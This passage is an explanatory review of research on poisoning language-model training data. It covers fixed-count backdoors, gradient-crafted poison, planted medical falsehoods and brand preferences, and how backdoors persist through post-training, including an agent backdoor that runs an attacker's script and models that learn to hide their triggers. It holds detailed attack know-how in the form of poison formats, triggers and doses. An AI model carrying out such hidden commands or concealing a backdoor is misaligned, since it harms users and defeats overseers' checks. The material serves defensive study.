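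The researchers varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched languages about equally often, regardless of how much clean data they had also seen. In another test, the researchers took copies of Pythia from three points in pretraining and trained each on only poisoned examples. The last copy had seen four times as much clean data as the first, but all three learned the backdoor after four batches.

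An equation that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Pythia results has no term for the amount of clean data:

attack success rate = 0.0047^(0.37^b)

Here b appears to be the number of fully poisoned batches. The equation gives a success rate of 14% after one batch, 48% after two and 90% after four. The researchers caution that many other formulas would fit about as well, and that small changes to the data could produce a different one. In their fine-tuning runs, success also seemed to depend on the number of poisoned examples, and at most very weakly on the size of the dataset.

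How the poison is spread out matters somewhat. At each training step, a model processes a batch of examples and adjusts its weights once. Souly and colleagues varied how often a poisoned batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth) and how much of that batch was poisoned (10%, 25% or 50%). The frequency hardly mattered, but when more of each batch was poisoned, the model needed more poisoned examples in total. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data, so extra examples in the same batch are partly wasted. The four fully poisoned batches fit this idea, since they contained about 4,000 examples.

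If that's right, the headline figure of 250 documents may really reflect how many training steps include a poisoned document. At Pythia's batch size of about 2 million tokens, a corpus of 260 billion tokens fills about 124,000 batches, so 250 documents scattered among them would nearly all land in different batches. The number of poisoned documents and the number of steps that include one would then be almost the same, and the main experiment can't separate their effects.

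The distinction affects what an attacker has to do. Anthropic remarks that an attacker who could guarantee that one poisoned web page is included could make that page longer. If the attack depends on the number of training steps that include poisoned text, a longer page helps only when the developer's pipeline splits it and spreads the pieces across batches. Souly and colleagues didn't compare a few long documents with many short ones, so Anthropic's remark is untested.

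A later result doesn't fit the steps hypothesis well. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples to make it answer in German after a trigger. The model never did so in any of the nine runs with batches of 64 examples or fewer, but it did so 24% to 30% of the time in three of the six runs with larger batches. Under the hypothesis, small batches should have worked better because they give the model more separate steps on poisoned data. The paper also reports that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of the poison, which would not be expected if poisoning depended on either a fixed number or a fixed percentage of poisoned examples.

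### Whether the number holds for larger models

*Anthropic's Security Theater Makes Us All Less Safe*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, bluntly criticizes the study, comparing it to announcing a law of gravity after measurements a couple of inches apart. The post objects that Souly and colleagues tested four model sizes and one trivial attack, and estimates that commercial models are 13 to 130 times larger than the largest of the four. Some of this criticism is unfair, because the study also covers language switching and fine-tuning, and the blog's phrase "universal constant" overstates the paper's "near-constant". But the pretraining experiments do stop at 13 billion parameters.

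The researchers and their institutions have not been consistent about this limit. Anthropic's announcement states that it is unclear how far the trend will hold as models grow, and *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, by the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that worked on the study, refers to "every model we tested". But the title of Anthropic's announcement applies the result to models "of any size". Two of the researchers write on their Oxford research group's website that 250 documents can produce a backdoor "regardless of model size", though they add that attackers "may" need only a small, fixed amount. The paper by Souly and colleagues concludes that attacks become easier as models scale up. This is a prediction about larger models, which the blog rightly calls an extrapolation.

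Four sizes are still enough to reject the percentage rule within the range tested, which takes much less evidence than establishing a constant. They also put a rough limit on how fast the requirement could be growing. Suppose that the number of documents needed grows as Dᵃ, where D is the size of the corpus. A percentage rule means a = 1 and a true constant means a = 0. Since 100 documents were too few at 12 billion tokens and 250 were enough at 260 billion, the requirement grew by less than a factor of 2.5 while the data grew by a factor of 22. That gives

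a < ln 2.5 / ln 22 ≈ 0.3.

If growth at that rate continued up to 6 trillion tokens, the size of Olmo 3's corpus, the attack would need at most about 640 documents. If the number instead grew in proportion to the corpus, starting from 250 documents at 260 billion tokens, the attack would need about 5,800. The practical conclusion therefore holds even if the number isn't exactly constant.

This calculation assumes that nothing changes abruptly beyond 13 billion parameters. It also assumes that model and data grow together, as they did in the main runs, where larger models' ability to learn more from each example may have offset the dilution. Many developers now train well beyond 20 tokens per parameter, because extra data improves a small model without increasing the compute needed to run it. For a model of fixed size trained from scratch, Souly and colleagues varied the data only fourfold.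 The evidence therefore covers a 7-billion-parameter model trained on several trillion tokens less well than its size alone would suggest.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers some theory about why dilution matters so little. It gives an exact analysis of a model with a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a fraction π of the examples in one class and gives them the wrong label. If the neuron can only weigh fixed features of the input, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate is proportional to π^(−1/2). If the neuron can also learn a new feature, it learns to detect the trigger, and the strength needed is proportional to π^(−1/4). With 100 times less poison, the trigger must be 10 times stronger if the features are fixed, but only about 3 times stronger if the neuron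 can learn a new one. Experiments on small sets of images matched both exponents.

Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism for the near-constant number, but it is only a partial explanation. In their model, an attacker with a fixed number of poisoned examples still needs a trigger about twice as strong when the clean data grows 22-fold, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout. The poisoned fractions in the image experiments were also 1% or more, thousands of times higher than 0.00016%. Language models are also very different from a single neuron.

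### More complicated behaviour

The number of poisoned documents needed probably depends more on what the attacker wants to plant than on the size of the model. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that insert bad code or bypass safety training than ones that produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours require more poisoned data.

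*SilentCall* (2026) provides some evidence that the number depends on the behaviour being planted. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, using poison meant to plant a hidden tool call, an action that an AI agent takes without the user's knowledge. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, but the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750, even when poison made up nearly half the data, and it became common only from about 1,000. These results suggest that 250 is not a general number. They don't show that an agentic backdoor takes three or four times as much poison as a gibberish one, because fine-tuning examples and pretraining documents aren't interchangeable.

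The agentic backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining survived post-training, but their 0.1% poisoning rate amounted to roughly half a million documents, and nobody has shown that 250 would be enough for a comparable backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reaches roughly the right conclusion, that the 250-document result makes such attacks more plausible but does not prove that an attack could teach a frontier model to steal data.

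The experiments also don't test realistic post-training or whether an attacker could get documents into a real corpus. Anthropic argues that getting data into the corpus was already the attacker's main difficulty, more than the number of documents, and Graf and colleagues' estimates support this view.

### Poison that does not contain the behaviour

The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments contain examples of the behaviour the model learns, so a developer who suspected such an attack could search the corpus for strings that are often followed by gibberish. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can also learn a response to a prompt even if the two never appear together in its training data.

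They wanted to help the owner of a dataset prove that somebody had trained a model on it. The owner picks a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a secret response of up to 10 random tokens, then checks whether a suspect model predicts the response when given the prompt.

The method relies on gradients. Training on a piece of text pushes a model's weights in a particular direction, which researchers can calculate. Bouaziz and colleagues calculated the direction in which the secret would push an already trained model. They then adjusted other sequences of tokens until the combined push from these sequences pointed the same way. In symbols, they maximised

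cos(g_secret, Σ g_poison),

where each g is a gradient. The cosine is 1 when the two directions coincide. A new model that trains on the adjusted sequences moves toward knowing the secret without having seen it.

They tested this on models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, with poison making up 0.003% of the tokens. In the largest model, every token of the secret response was among the model's 20 most likely predictions, compared with 80% of the tokens in the middle model, 20% in the smallest and about 0.04% by chance. This test is lenient because the model only has to rank the tokens highly, not produce the response. It can show that a model was trained on the data, but an attacker who wants a particular output would need more. The attacker would also need a reasonably similar model to calculate the gradients, though the poison did carry over between model sizes and,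 less reliably, to a different tokenizer.

Bouaziz and colleagues also independently tested whether the amount of poison or its share of the corpus matters. They doubled the 360-million-parameter model's corpus from 5 billion tokens to 10 billion, then to 20 billion, and halved the poisoning rate each time. The score stayed nearly level, at 25%, 25% and 20%. They conclude that a "critical mass" of about 120,000 tokens matters more than a ratio, although the rates they give work out at 150,000. All three runs used the same amount of poison, so the results support the view that the amount needed is fixed, but they don't show where the threshold lies.

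A developer can't find this kind of poison by looking for the planted behaviour, because no document contains both the prompt and the response. Fragments of the secret response do appear repeatedly in the paper's examples of the poison, but a developer who doesn't know the secret would have no reason to notice them.

Ordinary quality filters do much better. The poison reads as nonsense, and a standard quality classifier run by Bouaziz and colleagues rated every piece as low quality. They report that a perplexity filter would work too, but they give no comparison figure for clean text. The runs repeat the same few sequences many times, so deduplication might remove some of the copies. Bouaziz and colleagues left designing less conspicuous poison to future work.

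General filtering is therefore a better defence against this attack than searching for known triggers. It might also stop many of Souly and colleagues' documents, which are mostly random tokens too.

### Where the share still matters

A fixed number of poisoned documents makes sense for a backdoor with a rare trigger. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they don't show the model how to behave normally after it, and adding more of them does little to counteract the poison. This explanation is informal, but it implies that other kinds of poisoning should behave differently.

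General damage to a model does seem to follow the share. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how much a model's perplexity on clean text rises when a fraction ε of its pretraining tokens is corrupted:

Δ(ε) = perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of a matching clean model − 1.

In the paper's experiments with random corruption, Δ grows approximately as a power of ε, with an exponent that depends on the model's size and how long it has trained. The damage does not suddenly appear at some small number of documents. An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general therefore has to corrupt more documents as the corpus grows, and a few pages of nonsense are unlikely to be enough.

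It is less clear whether planting an opinion depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the corpus. In Graf and colleagues' smallest model, the preference for the favoured company or product rose gradually, with no visible threshold: by 3 percentage points when the poison made up 0.001% of tokens, by 9.5 points at 0.01% and by 18.6 points at 0.1%. But when the corpus size is fixed, the number and share of poisoned documents rise together, so these figures can't separate their effects. The early backdoor experiments had the same limitation. A planted opinion also competes with whatever else the corpus contains on the subject, so 250 documents would presumably have more effect if they were about an obscure company than if they were about Renault.

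## Planting false facts and preferences

A planted claim works without a trigger, but it has to compete with other text about the subject in the corpus. Researchers have tested this with false facts, such as medical misinformation, and with preferences, such as favoring one car maker over another.

### False medical claims

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted false medical articles in copies of The Pile, a public corpus. They chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile contains more than 14 million references to these topics, according to the news site TechSpot. The researchers used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to write the articles, replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of the three fields with them, and trained language models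 on the altered copies. These models produced more misinformation about the targeted topics and more harmful content about other medical subjects.

They then reduced the share of false text and still found an effect when it made up 0.001% of the training tokens. Tangermann's Futurism article, *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the paper on one such run. The researchers spent $5 generating 2,000 false articles about vaccines, which replaced 1 million of 100 billion tokens, and harmful content rose by 4.8%.

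*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) describes the scoring as a blinded clinical review, meaning that the reviewers did not know which model had written a passage. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the prompts were adversarial, so the increase may be different for a patient asking an ordinary question. TechSpot also reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the 0.001% dose, but this means little without the matching figure for a clean model.

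Alber and colleagues also estimated that poisoning a larger model, Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. That is 20 times as many articles for a corpus 20 times as large, so the estimate assumes that the attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the corpus. If success depends on the number of articles instead, as it did for the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues, 2,000 might be enough for LLaMA 2 as well.

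The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks the researchers used. This is likely because such benchmarks consist mostly of exam questions with fixed answers. Few of these questions concern any particular planted claim, and none tests a model's long-form answers.

Even when a benchmark score falls, the falsehood of the training data may not be the cause. Tian and Rizoiu trained a 9-billion-parameter model on false statements about capital cities, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 4.4 points. For a model trained on true statements instead, the drop was only 0.3 points smaller.

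Instruction tuning and careful prompting didn't repair the medical models, so Alber and colleagues tried checking the answers. They used a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. Their program finds the medical terms in an answer and compares what the answer states about them with the graph. It caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. The F1 score combines recall (R), the share of harmful content that the program catches, with precision (P), the share of flagged content that is really harmful:

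F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A recall of 0.919 and an F1 score of 0.857 imply a precision of about 0.80, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. Harmful answers are probably rarer in ordinary use than in the test, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags there.

NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, adds that the check works with any model and runs on consumer hardware. The program treats false statements the same way whether they come from poisoned data or the model's ordinary mistakes. But it can only check what the graph covers, and a database of established facts can't settle a question of preference, such as whether Citroën makes better cars than Renault.

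### Preferences for one company over another

Graf and colleagues tested planted preferences by training models from scratch with 65 million, 150 million, 260 million, 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 40 tokens of Olmo 3's web data per parameter, or 52 billion tokens for the largest. The poison favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna, pairs taken from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. The team wrote the poison as a conversation between a user and an assistant, as a question and answer with shorter labels, and as plain text with no labels. It made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens.

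For each pair of companies, the researchers wrote 60 questions with answers that favour one company, on grounds such as safety, cost or comfort. They used 40 for training and kept 20 for testing. The training texts were about 50 tokens each, so each of the 40 had to be repeated about 26,000 times to fill 0.1% of the largest model's corpus.

Graf and colleagues' test compares how likely a model is to produce each of two versions of an answer, without having it write either. For example, they took an answer that favours Citroën and swapped the names to produce one that favours Renault. The score is how often the attacker's version is more likely, so 50% means no preference and 100% means the attacker's version is always more likely. Clean models scored between 51.3% and 56.5%, so the researchers report the poison's effect as the difference from a clean model of the same size.

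For the 1.3-billion-parameter model and the conversation format, the differences in percentage points were:

| Share of tokens poisoned | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

At the highest dose, the poison raised the pretrained model's score from 52.5% to 71.5%. Graf and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour, and only 2.6 of the 19.0 points remained. Even that remainder is doubtful, because it corresponds to only one or two of the test's 60 held-out comparisons across the three pairs of companies, and the effect no longer grows with the dose after fine-tuning. With the unlabelled format, fine-tuning reduced the shift from 18.2 points to −0.3. The smallest model kept more of the bias, 7.4 of 18.6 points in the conversation format.

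### Competition from the rest of the corpus

A simple calculation shows why a claim might need more poison than a rare trigger does. Suppose that a question is followed in the corpus by a false answer f times and by a true answer t times. A model that just reproduced these frequencies would give the false answer with probability

P(false) = f / (f + t).

With a rare trigger, t is zero, so even a few poisoned documents face no competition. With a false claim, the result depends on how many true statements about the subject the corpus contains. If there are 250 false statements, P(false) is 96% with 10 true ones and 2.4% with 10,000. An attacker would then have to plant more false statements as the corpus grows, because a larger corpus usually contains more true ones.

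The formula treats true and false statements alike, and there is some evidence that training does too. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, where 50% would mean no preference. When the errors for each type of problem followed a single false rule, the correct solution received between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on the size of the model. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. Training with a different false rule did produce a preference for the correct solution, so consistency doesn't explain everything. Still, the results suggest that falsehood alone won't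 stop a model from learning a story, and an organised attacker can easily keep a false story consistent.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the training of models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 facts, varying the share of statements that were false. The models preferred the false answer 5% to 9% of the time when 10% of the statements were false, 27% to 33% when half were, and more than 55% when at least 90% were. The preference often flipped abruptly for individual facts, so a smooth average can hide a separate threshold for each fact.

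Tian and Rizoiu's results look similar. When they trained two small models on 500 false statements about each chosen capital and 465 true ones, the models preferred the false capital in 18 of 33 cases. With 1,000 false statements, the models always preferred it. In both experiments, however, the number of false statements rose along with their share, so neither shows that the true statements limited the effect of the false ones.

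Plausible false claims also hold up better once planted, perhaps because they conflict less with earlier training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to believe 24 false claims, one at a time. They were testing ways for developers to edit a model's knowledge, not simulating an attack. For each claim, they used 40,000 generated documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Plausible claims mostly survived a four-turn debate in which another model argued against them. Claims that contradict basic science held up less well. A model trained to treat gravity as an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

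Some results don't fit the competition account. Churina and colleagues found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, although the models' original training data presumably contained many more true statements about the common facts. Accurate text must also have heavily outnumbered Alber and colleagues' 2,000 vaccine articles.

Graf and colleagues' figures are another problem for it. Because their larger models trained on more text, the 709-million-parameter model at one poisoning rate trained on about as much poison as the 65-million-parameter model at ten times that rate. The researchers don't make this comparison, but their results for the pretrained models allow it:

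| Model size (parameters) | Share of tokens poisoned | Poisoned tokens | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

In both comparisons, similar amounts of poison produced similar shifts in the smaller and larger models, much as with Souly and colleagues' backdoor. If the share of poison determined the effect, the smaller model should have shifted much more. Here too, though, the larger model may have learned more from each example.

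A planted claim may compete only with text that answers the same question. The web contains a lot about Citroën and Renault, but probably few pages that compare the comfort of their cars. The test questions also closely resemble the planted ones, so they may work a bit like a trigger. This would explain Graf and colleagues' results, though not why common facts shifted more in Churina and colleagues' experiment. If this explanation is right, attackers would do best by targeting narrow questions that few people have written about, and a large corpus would offer less protection than the formula suggests.

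### From likelihoods to answers

Graf and colleagues did not score written answers, so a score of 71.5% doesn't mean that a model would recommend Citroën in 71.5% of its answers. When asked which car to buy, it might list the strengths of both or ask about the user's budget. Their comparison also gives the same result whether the attacker's version is slightly more likely under the model or a thousand times more likely.

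Checking only whether a model ranks the true answer above the false one can miss a large change. In Tian and Rizoiu's smallest model, some facts still passed a direct test after poisoning because the true capital remained more likely than the false one. But the per-token ratio between the two had fallen from about 100 million to 1 to about 1.2 to 1. Some of the models also wrote the false capital even though the true one scored higher, and the reverse never happened. A small shift in a likelihood test like Graf and colleagues' could therefore understate the effect on answers, which can only be measured by scoring the answers themselves.

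Poisoning can make a model reliably get a fact wrong in direct tests but have only a limited effect on its other behaviour. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a game on eight models of 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, though the largest uses only 3 billion at a time. In the game, a model sees eight cities, one of which is the capital of a given country. It answers seven yes-or-no questions about whether the capital is among four of the cities, and a fixed rule picks the city that best fits its answers. After heavy poisoning, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests. In the game, however, the rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than for models trained on true statements.

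Part of this gap arises because the rule is designed to tolerate one wrong answer. But the smallest model favoured the false capital's side in only 42.4% of single questions that separated the two capitals, compared with 27% to 29% for clean models. The poison also caused errors other than the planted one. Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, picked the right city 61.7% of the time instead of 88.1%, and in most of the additional mistakes it picked a city other than the false capital.

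Training on the true capitals afterwards corrected the direct answers but not always the answers in the game. In one model whose poison had replaced the true statements, accuracy in the game after correction was 10.8%, slightly worse than guessing. When the poison had been added to the true statements, which is all an outsider can do, accuracy was 82.7%.

These doses were far higher than an outsider could expect to achieve. In the two smallest models, false statements made up about 35% of the training tokens. The game shows how a thoroughly planted fact behaves, but it does not test whether a small dose would plant one.

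Slocum and colleagues' false claims had more effect on related tasks than Tian and Rizoiu's poison did. After training on documents that gave the usual temperature for baking cakes as 450°F, instead of 350°F, the model used the false temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. The variety of the documents may explain the difference. Tian and Rizoiu repeated five sentence templates, while Slocum and colleagues used generated news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and found that this variety was a main reason why the claims carried over to other tasks. Such choices may matter more than model size. *PoisonForge* (2026), which poisoned the fine-tuning data of 12 open models, also found that the design of the poison had more effect than the size of the model. Writing varied documents would take an attacker more work than copying one comment thousands of times, though a language model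 can do most of it.

Tian and Rizoiu also tested written answers, using real misinformation. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in the Australian state of New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists during that season's bushfires. Police had actually taken various kinds of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 people with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers continued training a Qwen model (identified differently in the paper's main text and appendix) on data that included 100 passages from the posts (1.76% of the tokens). They then asked the model for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

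Across three training runs on the original posts, 15 of 36 answers included the false claim that police had arrested people for arson. The claim appeared in 3 of 36 answers from models trained on corrected versions of the posts, and in 1 of 36 from models trained on unrelated text. Most of the prompts did not mention arson, and 13 of the 15 false claims came in response to those prompts.

Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the number 183. Others mentioned 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so searching for the false number would have missed more than half of them. To find out which part of the posts led to the false answers, Tian and Rizoiu rewrote the passages. When the passages gave the correct number, 24, but described the people as arrested for arson, 7 of 12 answers repeated the claim about the arrests. When the passages gave 183 but described the charges correctly, no answers repeated it.

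## Whether planted behaviour survives later training

An attacker who poisons pretraining data cannot control what the developer does next. Post-training changes the same weights that store the planted behaviour, so it may overwrite that behaviour by accident. Safety training may also remove the behaviour directly if it is something developers already train models not to do, such as answering harmful requests.

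There are also reasons to expect planted behaviour to last. Post-training is short compared with pretraining. Hu and colleagues, for example, pretrained their models on 100 billion tokens but fine-tuned them on only about 144,000 examples. And clean post-training data, like clean pretraining data, doesn't contain a backdoor's trigger.

A standard approximation makes the question more precise. One small training step on clean text changes the model's loss on the planted behaviour (a measure of how unlikely the model finds it) by about

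−η (g_clean · g_planted),

where η is the size of the step and each g is a gradient. If the clean text and the planted behaviour pull the weights in opposing directions, the product of the gradients is negative, the loss rises and the behaviour fades. If they pull in unrelated directions, the product is close to zero and the behaviour stays. Theory doesn't predict which will happen in a given case, so researchers have to train models and test them.

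### Four attacks through one pipeline

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* reports the first systematic test. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the tokens used to pretrain models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters. The poison consisted of imitation conversations. An outsider can't know how a developer will mark the turns of a conversation, so the researchers copied the formats of five other models and avoided the one they used themselves. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the models on helpful conversations and safe answers, and trained them on pairs of better and worse answers.

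| Attacker's aim | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model produce gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in response to up to 100% of prompts |
| Make the model repeat its prompt, which may be confidential | Yes | All but the smallest model leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Make the model answer harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
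| Make the model prefer a product or a false fact | No | Consistent bias towards the planted side |

The researchers call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model. This standard is lenient, but the gibberish backdoor would meet a much stricter one. The backdoor worked about as well with 0.01% of the tokens poisoned as with 0.1%.

The researchers conclude that safety training overwrote the third backdoor, but the backdoor may have been weak from the start. The poisoned models did react to the trigger, often with incoherent text, and the researchers suggest that the models weren't capable enough to learn the full pattern. They had pretrained the models on only about 5% of the data used for a complete model of this type. They also give sample outputs from before post-training, but no success rates for that stage. If the backdoor was already weak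 then, its absence later is poor evidence that safety training works.

### How clean training wears a backdoor down

Souly and colleagues measured directly how a backdoor fades. They trained a Pythia model until their language-switching backdoor worked nearly every time, then continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.5 billion tokens. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the earlier batches, but not in a simple way. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

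In a separate run, they inserted five poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's pretraining and then completed the original schedule. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each doubling of clean training reduced it by about the same amount. A backdoor that fades this way weakens fastest at first and can then linger.

Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after the poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes made the model switch to German too, but a little clean training mostly stopped this. That helps the attacker, because a developer is less likely to set off the backdoor by accident.

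Training that targets the planted behaviour works much faster. Souly and colleagues treated answering in German as a stand-in for harmful behaviour, and fine-tuned their poisoned models on German questions with English answers. In the Pythia model, 2,000 of these examples cut the attack's success rate to almost zero. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had poisoned during fine-tuning, 100 examples cut it to below 30%. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose examples this well, unless safety training already covers the behaviour.

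Enough untargeted training can have the same effect. Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answer harmful requests, then fine-tuned the model on harmless instructions. The backdoor's success rate was close to zero after 100,000 examples.

Results from other studies differ on how well backdoors planted in fine-tuning last. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training switched off a backdoor that made models answer harmful requests. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning on 5,000 solved programming tasks reduced the success rate of a coding agent's backdoor from 100% to 40% in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 49% in a 3-billion-parameter one. A version designed to last kept success rates of 80% and 74%, respectively. *Sleeper Agents*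 (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) found that adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour, can teach the model to recognise its trigger more accurately and so hide the backdoor.

All three studies planted the backdoor after pretraining, at a stage that someone who can only publish web pages usually can't reach. They show that persistence varies, but not how long a backdoor planted through web text would last.

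### An agent that runs an attacker's command

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues published the most complete test so far. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of the FineWeb corpus, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. They then turned each model into a command-line agent in three stages, using only clean data. The first stage was fine-tuning on examples of command-line work, general instructions and safety. The second was preference training on 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers. The third was reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agent for solving 200 command-line tasks.

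Before post-training, the backdoor rarely showed because the models hadn't yet learned the format in which users address the agent. It emerged once they learned that format during fine-tuning. In the most successful version of the attack, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command for 92.0% of test prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

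Preference training left this backdoor intact, although in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, preference training that drew on the same public collection of safety data switched a backdoor off. A likely reason is that the data consists of answers to harmful requests, so training on it directly opposes a backdoor that makes a model comply with such requests but has little to do with one that downloads a script.

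Reinforcement learning covered shell commands, but it corrects only behaviour the model produces during training. In a separate test on ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned agents produced the malicious command in 0.0% of attempts. If they behaved the same way during training, there were no malicious commands to penalise.

#### Two ways to write the poison

Hu and colleagues compared two designs. "Demonstrations" are imitation transcripts in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. "Declarations" are ordinary-looking technical documents, such as changelogs, forum answers and manuals, which state as fact that the trigger calls for the command. A language model wrote about 500,000 declarations, covering 10,000 topics in 50 styles.

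Demonstrations barely survived, with a best result of 3.2% after all three stages, compared with 92.7% for declarations. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a way of responding, which clean conversations then overwrite, while declarations teach a belief that the agent can act on in any format, but they didn't test this. The declarations also came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in 20, so variety may account for some of the difference.

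#### Two kinds of trigger

The rare trigger is an unusual string of characters that the attacker has to get into the agent's input. The ordinary trigger is any file path that includes a particular company's name, and the company's own staff would supply such paths. It worked just as well with paths that had not appeared in the poisoned data as with those that had.

With declarations, the largest agent scored 92.7% for the ordinary trigger and 10.5% for the rare one. Some of the gap may come from differences between the test tasks. The prompts with the ordinary trigger asked the agent to set up a system, and downloading and running a script is a normal way to do that. The prompts with the rare trigger gave it unrelated tasks, and Hu and colleagues had excluded requests to download or install anything.

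The controls have a related weakness. Hu and colleagues tested the rare-trigger prompts with the trigger removed, and the agents almost never produced the command. They do not describe a similar test for the set-up requests, such as putting a different company's name in the path, so it is unclear how selective the ordinary trigger is. If the backdoor also responded to other companies' paths, it would reach more victims, but developers would be more likely to notice it.

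### One success in 32 attempts

The 92.7% figure is a Pass@32 score, which counts a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts succeeds. Hu and colleagues also report Pass@1, the share of all attempts that succeeded, which estimates the risk in a single run. The table gives both scores for declarations at the 0.1% poisoning rate, after all three stages of post-training.

| Trigger | Model size (parameters) | Pass@32 | Range over three seeds | Pass@1 |
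|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
| Rare | 4 billion | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |

If every attempt had the same chance p of success, whatever the prompt, then

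Pass@32 = 1 − (1 − p)³².

For the largest agent and the rare trigger, p = 0.018 would give a Pass@32 of 44% if it were the same for every prompt. The measured figure is 10.5% because the successes are concentrated in a few prompts. The agent produced the command about one time in six on those prompts, and never in 32 attempts on the other 89.5%.

Pass@32 is a suitable measure when an attacker can have the same request repeated many times. Deployed agents mostly receive different requests, so Pass@1 is more informative for them. At the Pass@1 rates, the largest agent would produce the malicious command about 509 times in 1,000 requests containing the ordinary trigger, and 18 times in 1,000 containing the rare one.

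凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, rightly warns that 92.7% is neither the chance of a malicious command in a single run nor the share of runs in which a script was executed. Hu and colleagues only checked whether the agent's output contained the command. They had a language model assess a sample of these commands, and it judged that 98.5% of those from the ordinary trigger and 93.7% of those from the rare trigger could download and run the script.

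### Half a million documents or 2,500

Hu and colleagues report in their abstract that the largest model reached a success rate of roughly 92% and that success stayed above zero even at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%. These results come from different attacks. The first used the ordinary trigger and about 500,000 poisoned documents, while the second used the rare trigger and 2,500.

The table shows single runs with declarations, again measured after all of post-training. The first row is the best of the three seeds whose average was 10.5%.

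| Poisoned documents | Trigger | Model size (parameters) | Corpus (tokens) | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | Rare | 4 billion | 100 billion | 20.0% | 3.96% |
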